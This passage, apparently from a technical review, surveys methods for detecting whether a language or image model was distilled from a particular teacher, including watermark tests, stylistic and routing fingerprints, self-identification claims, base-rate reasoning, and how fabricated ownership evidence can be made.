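The calculation doesn't assume that tokens are independent, so it avoids the errors that repeated phrases caused in the token-counting test. It also works for any watermark with a key, because the verifier never uses the watermark's own detector. But a p-value below 0.001 requires more decoys, and each takes about 27 minutes on one GPU. A bank of 1,000 keys takes about 450 GPU-hours, and a p-value of one in a million would take about 450,000. The owner can reuse the bank for every suspect, so each further test takes only about 1.6 GPU-hours.

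### Unlucky keys

As with token counting, the guarantee holds only on average over all the keys an owner might have drawn. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, found that false-positive rates can differ widely between keys in real text watermarks. In their reconstruction of OpenAI's textGrain, the average rate stayed near the advertised 1%, but the rates for some keys were well above it.

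WM-Basin's false positive rate also varies by key. At a 5% threshold, the median key flagged 4.3% of the answer sets from unrelated models. One key in 20 flagged at least 12%, and the worst flagged 23% to 26%, depending on the context length. Chang and colleagues calculate that chance alone would rarely push the worst of 1,000 keys above 13.5%. They treat the 129 answer sets as independent, but the sets come from only 43 models, so chance may explain more of the excess than they estimate.

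Dao and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold. An owner who wants an overall false-positive rate of 1% could allow a 0.5% chance of an unlucky key and a 0.5% false-positive rate for the other keys. The p-value threshold is then the product of the two, one in 40,000. WM-Basin would need 39,999 decoys to reach it, which would take about 18,000 GPU-hours. The owner would need much less compute to test a key on models known to be unrelated before using it, as Fernandez and colleagues do for token counting.

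### Results on 1,200 students

Chang and colleagues ran WM-Basin on the same students that had exposed the weakness of the token-counting test. These students covered 24 architectures and had between 135 million and 8.2 billion weights. The table shows the share of students that each test identified.

| Tokens of context | WM-Basin, 1% false positives | Token counting, 1% | WM-Basin, 0.1% false positives | Token counting, 0.1% |
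|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 52% | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 78% | 29% | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 65% | 7% | 45% | 1.3% |

The advantage also held for other teachers, watermarks and temperatures. With three tokens of context and a false-positive rate of 1%, WM-Basin identified 76% of the students of gpt-oss-120B and at least 97% of those of the other three teachers. When the student's maker lowered the teacher's temperature from 1.0 to 0.5, WM-Basin still identified 51%, while token counting identified 2%.

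The comparison is a little unfair to the older test, because Sander and colleagues have since improved it by giving more weight to positions where the teacher was uncertain. In an experiment with one student architecture and one token of context, the new weighting raised the test's detection rate from 28% to 60% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But with three tokens of context, the rate stayed at 2%, while WM-Basin reached 84%.

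WM-Basin did as well or better with more text. The older test did best with about half a million tokens and then got worse, because later text repeated contexts it had already counted and added mostly noise.

### The Gemma students

Token counting outperformed WM-Basin in some settings with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, two small open models from Google. With one token of context and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, token counting identified 88% of the Gemma-2-2B students and WM-Basin identified 7%. For Gemma-3-1B, the rates were 14% and 2%. With two tokens of context, token counting identified 44% of the Gemma-2-2B students and WM-Basin identified 2%. With three, neither test identified any of them at this false-positive rate.

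Chang and colleagues observe that WM-Basin mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, and conclude that a student can't avoid detection without losing the skill its maker wanted. The Gemma students fit the observation. After training, Gemma-2-2B solved about 11% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Gemma-3-1B solved about 2%. But the older test detected the watermark in the Gemma-2-2B students, so WM-Basin missed a watermark that was present.

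The conclusion also doesn't hold for Qwen3-8B-Base, whose students can learn the task well and still escape detection. With three tokens of context, they solved 87% of the problems, but WM-Basin identified only 24% of these students at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Students built from three other Qwen3 models solved 90% to 92% of the problems, and WM-Basin identified 88% to 92% of those students.

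The two tests use the same text, so a verifier can run both without extra queries. Each test would need a threshold of 0.5% to keep the overall false-positive rate at 1%.

### How the student was trained

The high detection rates come from students trained only on watermarked solutions. Chang and colleagues also mixed watermarked and unmarked solutions from the same teacher, keeping the total at 1,900 and using three tokens of context. When at most 10% were watermarked, WM-Basin did no better than chance. It identified over 90% of students, at a false-positive rate of 1%, once the watermarked share reached 75%.

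A rough calculation gives similar results. With fully watermarked data, the test identified 99% of comparable students at this rate. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the claimed key must score about 4.7 standard deviations above the average decoy. If this lead shrinks in proportion to the watermarked share, it would be 3.5 standard deviations at 75%, enough to identify 88% of students. At 10% it would be under half a standard deviation, enough to identify about 3%, hardly more than the 1% expected by chance.

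Detection also depends on how complex a change training can make to the weights. All these students were trained by adding the product of two thinner matrices to each weight matrix. The dimension the thinner matrices share, called the rank, limits this complexity. For a weight matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, rank 16 means training about 66,000 numbers and rank 512 about 2.1 million, compared with 4.2 million in the full matrix. WM-Basin identified every student trained at rank 512, the default in these experiments, but only 16% at rank 16. Low ranks are common because they save memory, so many developers would evade the test unintentionally. The number of passes through the data mattered less, and 78% of students were detectable after a single pass.

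### Asking about the right subject

The verifier must also guess what the student learned from the teacher. Chang and colleagues tested 100 students trained on OpenR1-Math, a collection of maths problems, using five kinds of prompts and rebuilding both tests for each kind. The table gives the shares of students identified at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Prompts | WM-Basin, 1 token of context | Token counting, 1 token | WM-Basin, 3 tokens | Token counting, 3 tokens |
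|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math (new problems) | 100% | 49% | 83% | 12% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 74% | 49% | 38% | 7% |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 14% | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| Code | 5% | 19% | 4% | 2% |
| Chat | 1% | 4% | 1% | 4% |

WM-Basin lost much of its power even when moved from one set of maths problems to another, and on code it did worse than token counting with one token of context. A negative result is therefore weak evidence about what a model learned outside the tested subject. An owner who can't guess the subject could test several, but each needs its own bank of keys and a stricter threshold. Testing five subjects would take about 2,250 GPU-hours, and each would need a false-positive threshold of 0.2% to keep the overall rate at 1%.

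In the main experiments, the verifier also had the advantage of using the same system prompt that the student's maker had put before every maths problem. In the experiment with five kinds of prompts, it used a different system prompt. With three tokens of context and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, WM-Basin then identified 45% of the students on OpenR1-Math problems, compared with 80% to 88% in similar groups tested with the original prompt. A real verifier would usually not know the original prompt, so the lower figure is more realistic.

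### Compression and further training

Chang and colleagues next modified finished students and tested them again. The table gives results for three tokens of context and a false-positive rate of 1%. The last column shows how far each change moved the weights along the watermark direction Δ_wm. A negative number means the weights moved back towards an unmarked student.

| Change to the student | WM-Basin | GSM8K accuracy | Movement along Δ_wm |
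|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 70.7% | 0 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 99% | 70.0% | −0.0001 |
| 4-bit quantisation (NF4) | 79% | 41.2% | −0.027 |
| 4-bit quantisation (uniform) | 25% | 45.4% | −0.012 |
| Setting the smallest 10% of weights to zero | 94% | 77.3% | −0.006 |
| Setting the smallest 20% to zero | 82% | 57.6% | −0.035 |
| Setting the smallest 30% to zero | 26% | 28.9% | −0.089 |
| Reinforcement learning on school maths | 93% | 68.5% | 0.000 |
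| Reinforcement learning on logic puzzles | 100% | 66.0% | 0.000 |
| Reinforcement learning on following instructions | 100% | 66.1% | 0.000 |
| Further training on maths in eight languages | 4% | 75.0% | −0.007 |
| Further training on code and science | 1% | 71.3% | −0.146 |

Mild compression had almost no effect on detection. Stronger compression made the students harder to identify but also much worse at maths, so Chang and colleagues regard those students as unusable. A better 4-bit method might preserve more of the accuracy, and probably more of the watermark too. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B to imitate a watermarked version of itself and then compressed it with three 4-bit methods. Their detector still recognised 98% to 99% of the compressed models' texts at a false-positive rate of 5%.

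The results for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy, offer limited reassurance because the runs used only 10 to 20 students each and barely changed them. Across all three context lengths, the weights moved by a total of 0.05 to 0.25, compared with 2.7 to 4.8 for further training on text, and average GSM8K accuracy changed by at most 2.4 points. Large-scale reinforcement learning would move the weights much further, and these experiments don't show whether the watermark would still be detectable afterward.

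Further training on ordinary text was by far the most effective way to hide the watermark. Two passes through 1,900 unmarked solutions to code and science problems reduced WM-Basin's detection rate to between 1% and 2% for all three context lengths. Token counting did slightly better, identifying 3% to 15%. The students' GSM8K accuracy rose by one to five points, though they lost one to four points on harder maths problems. A student's maker could therefore hide the watermark with little loss of accuracy, and might do so unintentionally while adding other skills.

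Gloaguen and colleagues found the same weakness in their imitation of a watermarked Llama 2. After they trained all its weights on ordinary web text for 500 steps, their detector recognised 35% of its texts, down from 99%. They also found that a watermark fades fastest in the subject of the new training. Among the maths students, however, training on code and science did more damage than training on maths in other languages. It also moved the weights further, which may have mattered more than the subject. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) built a watermark into a model's last layer. Fine-tuning removes it less easily than earlier marks of this kind, but they still describe changes to a model after release as a major challenge.

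### Whether the student stays in the basin

With open-weight access, token counting still identified 82% to 97% of the students retrained on code and science, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Chang and colleagues therefore argue that further training changes what a student writes but does not move the student out of the basin. They add that at most 5.3% of the change in the weights was along the watermark direction.

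Neither observation settles the question. The open-weight test used the same solutions each student was trained on, which a verifier would seldom have. On new prompts, the detection rate fell by 41 to 87 percentage points. Chang and colleagues themselves say the result shows that the students still remember those solutions, not that the watermark survives in the weights.

The 5.3% isn't strong evidence either. In a model with billions of weights, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so we should expect a small share. The relevant measure is how far the student moved relative to the width of the basin. The table also shows that this movement predicts detection poorly. Training on maths in eight languages moved the weights by only 0.007 along the watermark direction and left 4% of students detectable, while setting a fifth of the weights to zero moved them five times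 as far and left 82% detectable.

### Rewriting the teacher's answers

A student's maker can also remove the watermark before training. When Pan and colleagues paraphrased the teacher's text with an older model, the student learned much less than it would have from the original. Chang and colleagues had a Qwen model rewrite the reasoning in each solution while keeping the final answer, and trained 20 students at each of three strengths.

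With three tokens of context and a false-positive rate of 1%, WM-Basin identified all the students trained on the original solutions, 70% of those trained on mildly rewritten ones, and none of those trained on moderately or aggressively rewritten ones. With one token of context, the watermark survived mild rewriting but not the stronger kinds. Students trained on rewritten solutions solved more than 77% of GSM8K problems on average, compared with 68% to 69% for those trained on the original text. So for maths at least, a good paraphraser can hide the watermark from a black-box test without making the student worse.

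### Why 5% was enough with open weights

WM-Basin fails when 10% of the student's training data is watermarked, although Sander and colleagues had earlier found strong evidence of a watermark at only 5%. They had the student's weights and could test 225,000 of its predictions on watermarked text, so even a slight bias added up to a very small p-value. WM-Basin uses only text the student generates, and most of that reflects the unmarked 90%.

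The 2024 student also carried a stronger watermark. Its training updated all its weights, and the watermark it learned from used two tokens of context instead of three and made green tokens more likely instead of leaving the average probabilities unchanged. These differences probably explain why even black-box token counting gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵ in 2024 when 10% of the data was watermarked, but never identified more than 2% of the students in the later dilution experiment.

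Chang and colleagues report only the two black-box tests for the diluted students. It is therefore unknown how many of these students an open-weight test would identify, or how much of the difference comes from access rather than the weaker mark.

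## Identifying a distilled model's teacher when no mark was planted

When a teacher carries no planted mark, a verifier has to rely on natural fingerprints. A copy of a model keeps many of the original's specific answers, but a distilled student mostly picks up its teacher's way of answering. Other models share much of this way of answering, so the verifier has to find the part that is unique to one teacher.

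### From words to grammar

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) distilled five larger models into GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The candidate teachers were two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2. The students learned to summarise texts, answer multiple-choice questions with reasoning, or follow general instructions.

Two obvious tests failed. The first measured how similar a student's wording was to each candidate teacher's. Its AUC was about 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. For a student of the smaller Llama answering science questions, the similarity was 0.54 with its teacher and 0.56 with both the larger Llama and Mixtral. This is probably because answers to the same question share many words, whichever model writes them. The second test measured how well each candidate predicted the student's text, but Gemma was especially poor at predicting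 its own student's film-review summaries.

Wadhwa and colleagues then replaced each word with its part of speech. "A sharp rise in" and "the slow decline of" both become determiner, adjective, noun, preposition. This removes the subject matter and keeps the sentence structure. They trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher by the 50 most common four-word patterns, then ran it on the students' answers. The table compares it with a classifier that used sequences of one to four actual words. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

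| Task | Word sequences | Part-of-speech patterns |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 58% | 60% |
| Medical summaries | 68% | 71% |
| Film-review summaries | 44% | 54% |
| Common-sense questions | 56% | 69% |
| Science questions | 48% | 51% |
| Questions about physical relationships | 50% | 59% |
| General instructions | 56% | 55% |

So actual words do carry some information once a classifier learns which ones matter, and grammar usually carries a little more.

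These are accuracies for single answers, and a verifier can collect hundreds. If the classifier were right on 55% of every student's answers, voting over 200 answers would almost always identify the right teacher. But a 55% average could also come from 90% accuracy on three students and 2.5% on the other two, in which case voting would fail for those two.

### Allowing for candidates that resemble everyone

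Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, found that a classifier can fail to identify the teacher. They tested twelve public models that various groups had built by further training two distilled students of DeepSeek-R1. Given ten candidate teachers, the part-of-speech classifier picked R1 for nine of the twelve models on maths prompts but for only one on conversation.

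Their own method, SCOUT, also uses part-of-speech patterns, but corrects for candidates whose style is close to everyone's. It averages each candidate's patterns into a profile and discards the 15% of patterns that vary least between candidates. The score for candidate T is

Z(T) = (1/σ_T) · (1/N) · Σᵢ [ δᵢ(T) − μᵢ(T) ],

where δᵢ(T) is the distance between the suspect's answer to prompt i and T's profile, μᵢ(T) is the average distance for the other candidates' answers to that prompt, and σ_T is the standard deviation of those distances. The lowest score wins.

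Suppose the other candidates are on average 0.30 from A's profile, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.50 from B's, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A suspect at 0.31 from A and 0.35 from B is nearer to A, but SCOUT picks B because the suspect's score is lower for B (−1.5) than for A (0.2). If the two best scores are too close, SCOUT names no teacher.

SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve models on all four prompt sets, and correctly did not identify it as the teacher of the two undistilled base models. This shows that R1's style can survive a good deal of later training, including reinforcement learning. The result is weaker evidence about other teachers, since all twelve models had the same teacher.

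A second experiment used three teachers, four candidates and 19 students for each of two subjects. SCOUT identified the teacher of 18 maths students and 15 conversation students, and accepted no candidate when the true teacher was missing from the list. Zero errors in 19 cases is still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 15%. On maths, SCOUT made the right decision in 74 of 76 cases when its threshold was set on students with other base models, but in only 58 of 76 when it was set on students of other teachers, a situation a real verifier will often face.

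Jang and colleagues also found that adding close relatives of the teacher to the list sharply reduced accuracy, and that further fine-tuning can make the original teacher impossible to identify. They advise against treating a match as conclusive.

### The teacher's confidence in the student's answers

A similar correction rescues the other test that failed for Wadhwa and colleagues. DistillTrace, the test that Huang and colleagues designed for models that handle images and text, measures how probable the teacher finds the suspect's answers. It also has four reference models answer the same queries. For each token with probability p, the teacher's confidence is log[p/(1 − p)], and L is the average over an answer. For query i, the verifier calculates

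Δᵢ = L(suspect's answer) − average L(reference models' answers).

If the teacher gives the suspect's answer a score of 4.0 and the references' answers an average of 4.1, the question was probably easy. A score of 2.1 for the suspect and an average of 1.6 for the references is better evidence that the suspect was distilled from that teacher. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences between the suspect's scores and the reference averages by size, and checks whether the positive differences outweigh the negative ones.

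The 200 queries have to resemble the student's training task, because a student imitates its teacher most closely on that task. Huang and colleagues used four tasks: geometry problems, image descriptions, maths questions about tables, and turning screenshots into web code. They distilled each of four teachers into four students on each task, making 64 students in all. The AUC was 0.85, but the test identified only 33% of students at a false-positive rate of 1%. With fewer than 50 queries, it identified almost none. Changes that a service can make without retraining also weakened the test. The share of students identified was 12% with a different system prompt and 10% with different sampling settings.

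With enough queries, even a slight, accidental resemblance can be statistically significant, as with next-token agreement, so the p-value from the Wilcoxon test can't replace a threshold measured on unrelated models.

### Image models and synthetic inputs

For image classifiers, the verifier may not have pictures like those the student learned from. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, generate similar pictures from the student's weights. They train a small network to turn random noise and a class label into an image that the student confidently assigns to that class. The image should also produce typical features inside the student, judged by the averages and standard deviations stored in the student's batch normalisation layers.

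The verifier sends N of these images to each candidate teacher and computes

S = (1/N) · Σₙ 1 / (Dₙ + ε),

where Dₙ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the student's and the candidate's probabilities for image n, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The candidate with the highest score wins. Because of the inverse, near-perfect agreement on a few images counts for more than moderate agreement on many.

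For text-to-image models, Shi and colleagues give the student and the candidate teacher an empty prompt and the same starting noise, then compare the resulting pictures with a standard measure of visual similarity. An empty prompt is a normal input for these models because their training usually omits the prompt for some examples, so the test needs no synthetic images as input.

| Students | Candidates | Guessing | Correct with 1 input | Correct with 100 inputs |
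|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifiers | 4 | 25% | 62% | 87% |
| ImageNet classifiers | 3 | 33% | 47% | 75% |
| Text-to-image models | 3 | 33% | 89% | 100% |

An alternative score that compares all the outputs at once reached 89% and 79% on the two classification tasks with 100 inputs. The perfect result for text-to-image models comes from ten public students. At least three of them, from the BK-SDM family, were made by removing blocks from the teacher as well as by distillation, so inherited weights may explain some of the resemblance.

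Picking the most likely teacher from several candidates is also easier than deciding whether one suspected teacher is the true one. Shi and colleagues paired each of the ten students with its true teacher and two others, and tested every pair separately. Their decisions were correct 86% of the time with 50 images and 80% with 100, compared with 67% for always answering "no".

The classifier test can identify the wrong teacher when the student and teacher have different architectures. A ResNet-18 distilled from a ResNet-50 had an average divergence of 9.45 from its teacher but 8.99 from a separately trained ResNet-18, so the test tended to identify the separately trained network as the teacher. The test also becomes unreliable when the teacher's outputs count for less than half of the training objective and true labels make up the rest, because the student may then be no closer to its teacher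 than to an independent network of its own architecture.

### Which experts a model uses

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, look for patterns in how a network routes tokens internally. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Li and colleagues record how often the router uses each expert for each subject (specialisation) and how often it uses each pair of experts together (collaboration). They expect a student to inherit some of these patterns from its teacher.

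Experts are numbered arbitrarily, so expert 5 in one model doesn't correspond to expert 5 in another. The method therefore searches for the renumbering that makes two models' profiles most similar. It then measures the remaining difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. However, it calculates movement from the experts' numbers, so shifting probability from expert 5 to expert 6 counts as less movement than shifting it to expert 40. The result therefore still depends partly on an arbitrary numbering.

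Many models have no experts, and users of a hosted service can't see its routing, so Li and colleagues train a proxy, called a Shadow-MoE, to imitate the model's text and examine the proxy's routing instead. They trained Moonlight, a public mixture-of-experts model, on answers to just 280 prompts. If the batch size they give for all distillation runs applies here, three passes through those answers amount to about six small updates. It is surprising that so little training would reveal much about the imitated model.

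The method was tested on nine pairs of students. In each pair, one student had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers and the other had trained on the same subject without them. The method had to pick the distilled student, so guessing would be right half the time. With a proxy for R1 only, it got eight of the nine pairs right. The reported accuracy is 94% because it is averaged over four subject groups. A text classifier trained on R1's answers got seven pairs right. With proxies for both teacher and student, the method got all nine right.

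Nine out of nine is unlikely to be luck, but the advantage over the text classifier is only one or two pairs. The experiment also included no students of other teachers, and a model distilled from a different reasoning model might look just as close to R1.

### Resemblance without teaching

All these methods treat resemblance between two models as evidence that one taught the other, but models can also resemble each other because they learned from the same public data. Suppose companies A and B train on the same web archive, and a verifier compares B's model with A's and with three others trained on different text. B's model will probably look most like A's, even if B never queried it.

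Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, measured how strong this effect can be. They gave models 250 factual prompts and compared the 20 tokens each model ranked highest at a late layer. They calculated similarity as the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Pythia models of different sizes, which share their training data but no weights, averaged 0.48. Three R1 students averaged only 0.39 with the base models whose weights they started from, and models with no documented link averaged 0.22. A correction for shared vocabulary reduced the first two figures to 0.35 and 0.33.

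The effect can occur between models from different developers. Cerebras trained models on the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, but with a different tokenizer and training recipe. Their corrected similarity to Pythia in the final output was 0.35, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives a similar example based on matching output tokens. A Pythia model scored 0.80 with a separately trained model that used nearly the same text, higher than the 0.77 it scored with its own fine-tuned copy.

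One way to separate a teacher's influence from the effect of shared training data is to compare the suspected student with an earlier version of it. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) measures how much more probable the student finds each candidate teacher's answers after the suspected distillation than before, which cancels out what the student had already learned. In tests by Jang and colleagues, this method identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve models on maths prompts, but of none on one set of conversation prompts and four on the other. When the earlier version had already been distilled, the method identified R1 for at most three models. An outsider may not have the right earlier version or know which one it is.

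*Poster* (2026), a preliminary study of distillation inference, instead trains two groups of comparison models on the same questions. One group learns from the teacher's reasoning and the other from reference answers, and the test measures which group the suspect resembles more. This controls for shared questions if the verifier can guess them. As with WM-Basin's decoy keys, the size of the second group limits how small the p-value can be, and reaching 0.01 requires at least 99 models in that group.

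Most of these methods also choose from a list of candidate teachers, so they can't identify a teacher that isn't on the list and may pick a related model from the list instead.

### When a model names another company

A model sometimes says that another company made it, which may reveal its teacher. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) treats such answers as evidence of distillation and uses adversarial prompts to provoke them. Alibaba's Qwen-Max called itself Claude in some answers. But Phi-4, which was explicitly designed to learn from GPT models, did not have the highest score on this test, and the paper acknowledges that a model may make up an identity.

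Models often name the wrong developer when asked who made them. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named a developer other than their own. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, with some models naming more than one. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists earlier cases, including Google's Gemini-Pro, which identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese. Public text contains many chatbot conversations, so a model can learn to repeat a famous name without having been distilled from that product.

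Such a claim is stronger evidence the more often real students make it compared with other models. Suppose 30% of OpenAI's students name OpenAI, and 12% of other models do, as in *Just Ask*. A verifier who thought there was a 10% chance that a model was OpenAI's student would raise that to about 22% after seeing the claim. That justifies a proper test but not an accusation. The true ratio could be higher or lower, since some of the five models may have learned from OpenAI's models.

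A model's failure to claim the teacher's identity is even weaker evidence than a claim, because a developer can set a model's stated identity with a system prompt or a little fine-tuning. A student that learns only a narrow subject may also never pick up the teacher's name. Li and colleagues tried self-identification on their nine pairs, and it detected none of the distilled students.

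## What a match proves about descent

A positive test shows that a suspect model resembles a teacher more than an unrelated model should. A verifier has to rule out several other explanations before concluding that someone built the suspect from that teacher. The suspect may come from a relative of the teacher, its maker may have got the teacher's text from someone else, the match may be a coincidence, or the accuser may have fabricated the evidence.

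### Open and closed lists of candidates

Many tests pick a teacher from a list of candidates. On a closed list, the verifier knows that the real teacher is one of the candidates and only has to find the best match. On an open list, the real teacher may be missing, or the suspect may have no teacher.

A method that works when every student's teacher is on the list may be much less reliable when some teachers are missing. Chen and colleagues' image pairs identified every listed teacher, but they also wrongly matched 28% of students whose teacher was absent to a listed one. At these rates, if half of a verifier's suspects had a listed teacher, 78% of the matches would be correct. If only a fifth did, 47% would be correct.

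The nearest candidate can be wrong even when the real base model is on the list. NVIDIA built Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5 from Llama 3.3, but *One Token Is Enough* found the model's answers closer to those of Qwen models (a distance of 0.303) than to those of any Llama model. Cogito v2.1, which comes from a DeepSeek base model, was at similar distances from its three nearest DeepSeek models (0.268 to 0.308), so distance alone gives no reason to trust the correct match more than the wrong one. The paper attributes the Nemotron result to heavy training after the base model was finished. If that training used text from Qwen models, the match would correctly identify the source of that text but not the source of the model's weights.

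### Parents, children and siblings

Most measures of resemblance are symmetric, so model A matches model B as well as B matches A. A match could therefore mean that B came from A, that A came from B, or that both came from a third model.

In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) compared how widely the weights are spread in each layer and found almost the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and two models fine-tuned from it, OpenR1-Qwen-7B and OpenThinker3-7B. The two fine-tuned models must also nearly match each other, although neither comes from the other. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) sort pairs of models into unrelated, same series and shared base. The shared-base category includes both a base model paired with its fine-tuned copy and two copies of the same base.

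A verifier who has the weights of three models can sometimes learn more. Suppose a base model C has just two weights, (0, 0), and two developers separately fine-tune it into A = (3, 0) and B = (0, 4). The siblings are 5 apart, further than either is from C. If someone instead fine-tuned A into B by the same step, B would be at (3, 4), and B and C would be furthest apart. As long as separate training runs move the weights in unrelated directions, the model outside the furthest pair lies between the other two in the family tree. But a chain running from B through A to C would give the same three distances, so the verifier still has to know which end came first. Release dates help, although a company may release a model long after training it.

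A planted mark shows the direction of descent, because a model finished before the owner planted the mark can't have inherited it. But it doesn't identify the immediate parent. If company B fine-tunes a marked model and company C then fine-tunes B's version, C's model may carry the mark even though C never dealt with the original owner.

### Text that arrived through someone else

A distilled student can inherit a watermark indirectly. Suppose a research group publishes answers from a watermarked model, a data vendor adds them to a larger collection, and a developer buys that collection and trains a model on it. A watermark test on the developer's model may then correctly come out positive. The result shows that the training data contained the teacher's text, but not who requested that text or whether the developer knew about it.

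An owner who used a different key for each customer could find out which customer's answers were used to train the model. In this example, though, the key would identify the research group.

Natural fingerprints can match through shared data alone, as they did for the Pythia and Cerebras models. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes dataset inference, a test of whether a suspect classifier treats the owner's training images differently from new ones. The test measures how far each image lies from the point where the classifier would change its answer. It flags any model trained on the owner's data, even one built independently, and can also flag a model trained only on similar data. On CIFAR-10, the highest score for an independent model was 90% and the lowest for a real copy was 73%, so no threshold could separate the copies from the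 independent models.

With open weights, a verifier has a better chance of distinguishing copying from training on shared data. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that networks with different random starting weights keep distinct weight fingerprints even after training on the same data in the same order. These fingerprints don't help with distillation, because a distilled student usually starts from different weights than its teacher did.

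### How common students are

Even a test that never confuses relatives will flag some unrelated models by chance. If π is the share of models that are students, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged model is a student:

P(student | flagged) = π·t / [ π·t + (1 − π)·f ].

Suppose 1 model in 100 is a student and a verifier tests 10,000 models. With one token of context and a strict threshold, WM-Basin had a true-positive rate of 79% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At these rates, it would flag 79 students and about 10 other models, so a flagged model would have an 89% chance of being a student. At a looser threshold, the rates were 92% and 5%, so it would flag 92 students and 495 other models, and that chance would fall to 16%.

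The 89% figure assumes that the other 9,900 models are unrelated to the teacher. Suppose 200 of them are the teacher's siblings or were trained on published copies of its answers, and the test flags half of these. The verifier would then flag 79 students, 100 relatives and 10 unrelated models, so only 42% of the flagged models would be students. A false-positive rate measured on unrelated models doesn't include these errors.

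The share of models assumed to be students is also a matter of judgement. If a company's accounts had sent a teacher millions of suspicious queries, an investigator might put the chance of distillation at 50% before running any test. A flag at the looser threshold would then raise that chance to 95%.

### Testing many models at once

Comparing every model with every other produces many false matches. *One Token Is Enough* tested whether two samples of answers came from the same model, using 165 true pairs and 27,060 false ones (each of 165 models paired with the other 164). At the threshold where the test wrongly rejected true pairs and wrongly accepted false ones at the same rate, that rate was 7.3%. The test would accept about 153 true pairs and 1,975 false ones, so only 7% of the accepted pairs would be correct.

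Some of the false pairs may be related after all. The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as an in-house model, but the model's distance from a Qwen3 model was 0.141, and two samples from a single model typically differ by 0.140. Such a close match is unlikely to be chance. The paper presents this as a finding about the answers the service returned, not about anyone's intentions, and discusses benign explanations.

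A verifier who tests 1,000 suspects and wants at most a 5% chance of accusing any innocent one needs a p-value of 0.00005 or less for each accusation. WM-Basin would need 19,999 decoy keys to reach that. It takes less work to screen all the suspects with one test and then examine the flagged ones with a different kind of test. Repeating the original test with the same key wouldn't be enough, since an unlucky key may flag the same innocent model again.

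### Evidence made to order

All these calculations assume that the accuser chose the test before looking at the suspect. A dishonest accuser can look for a test that the suspect will fail. Someone who tries a million random watermark keys on an innocent model should expect to find about one with a p-value of one in a million.

Shared wrong answers are just as easy to select. If two unrelated language models give the same wrong answer to 5% of 3,000 exam questions, someone can assemble a 40-question fingerprint with perfect agreement from those 150 questions.

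The usual safeguard is for the owner to register the evidence in advance by publishing a commitment, a short code computed from the key or the test questions. The code reveals nothing about them, but it lets a judge check later that the owner hasn't changed them. A trusted timestamp shows that the commitment is older than the suspect model. An accuser could still register a million keys and later reveal only one that happens to match, so the judge also has to know how many keys the accuser registered and multiply the p-value by that number.

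For image classifiers, Liu and colleagues showed that an accuser can prepare false evidence before the suspect model even exists. They used adversarial examples, pictures with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. The accuser trains a model F_A and several other models F, takes an ordinary picture with the true label y, and adjusts it into a picture x̂ that increases

L(F_A(x̂), y) + Σ β_F · L(F(x̂), y).

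Here L is the classification loss, the sum runs over the other models, and β_F is each model's weight. Separately trained classifiers tend to share weaknesses, so a picture that fools all of the accuser's models will often fool a model the accuser has never seen. The accuser registers 100 such pictures, with their wrong labels, as a fingerprint.

Liu and colleagues tested false claims on six published schemes, including DAWN and the entangled watermarks of Jia and colleagues. They set the judge's threshold at the average score of independent models and real copies, and the false claims beat it for all six schemes on all three datasets. In one CIFAR-10 test, the innocent model differed from the accuser's in architecture and training images. In the five schemes that count matching labels, it still gave the accuser's labels to between 69% and 94% of the pictures, above thresholds that ranged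 from 29% to 62%. A stricter threshold, set at the lowest score of any real copy, stopped some of the false claims.

The attack also worked on Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service. Rekognition gave 68% of the pictures the accuser's labels, which was above every scheme's threshold. The accuser needed only two extra models, and each took just over an hour to train.

*FIT-Print* (2025) found the same weakness in three methods that compare a suspect's outputs with the owner's. After the attack, independent models were about as close to the accuser's model as real copies were, or closer. *FIT-Print* proposes "targeted fingerprints" as a defence.

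### Imitated marks

Someone can also put an owner's real mark into a model that does not descend from the owner's. This is easiest when the mark is readable, like the equation "x137 = 666" that Ma and colleagues hid in reasoning traces. Anyone who noticed it could post it on thousands of public web pages, and models trained on those pages might learn to complete it.

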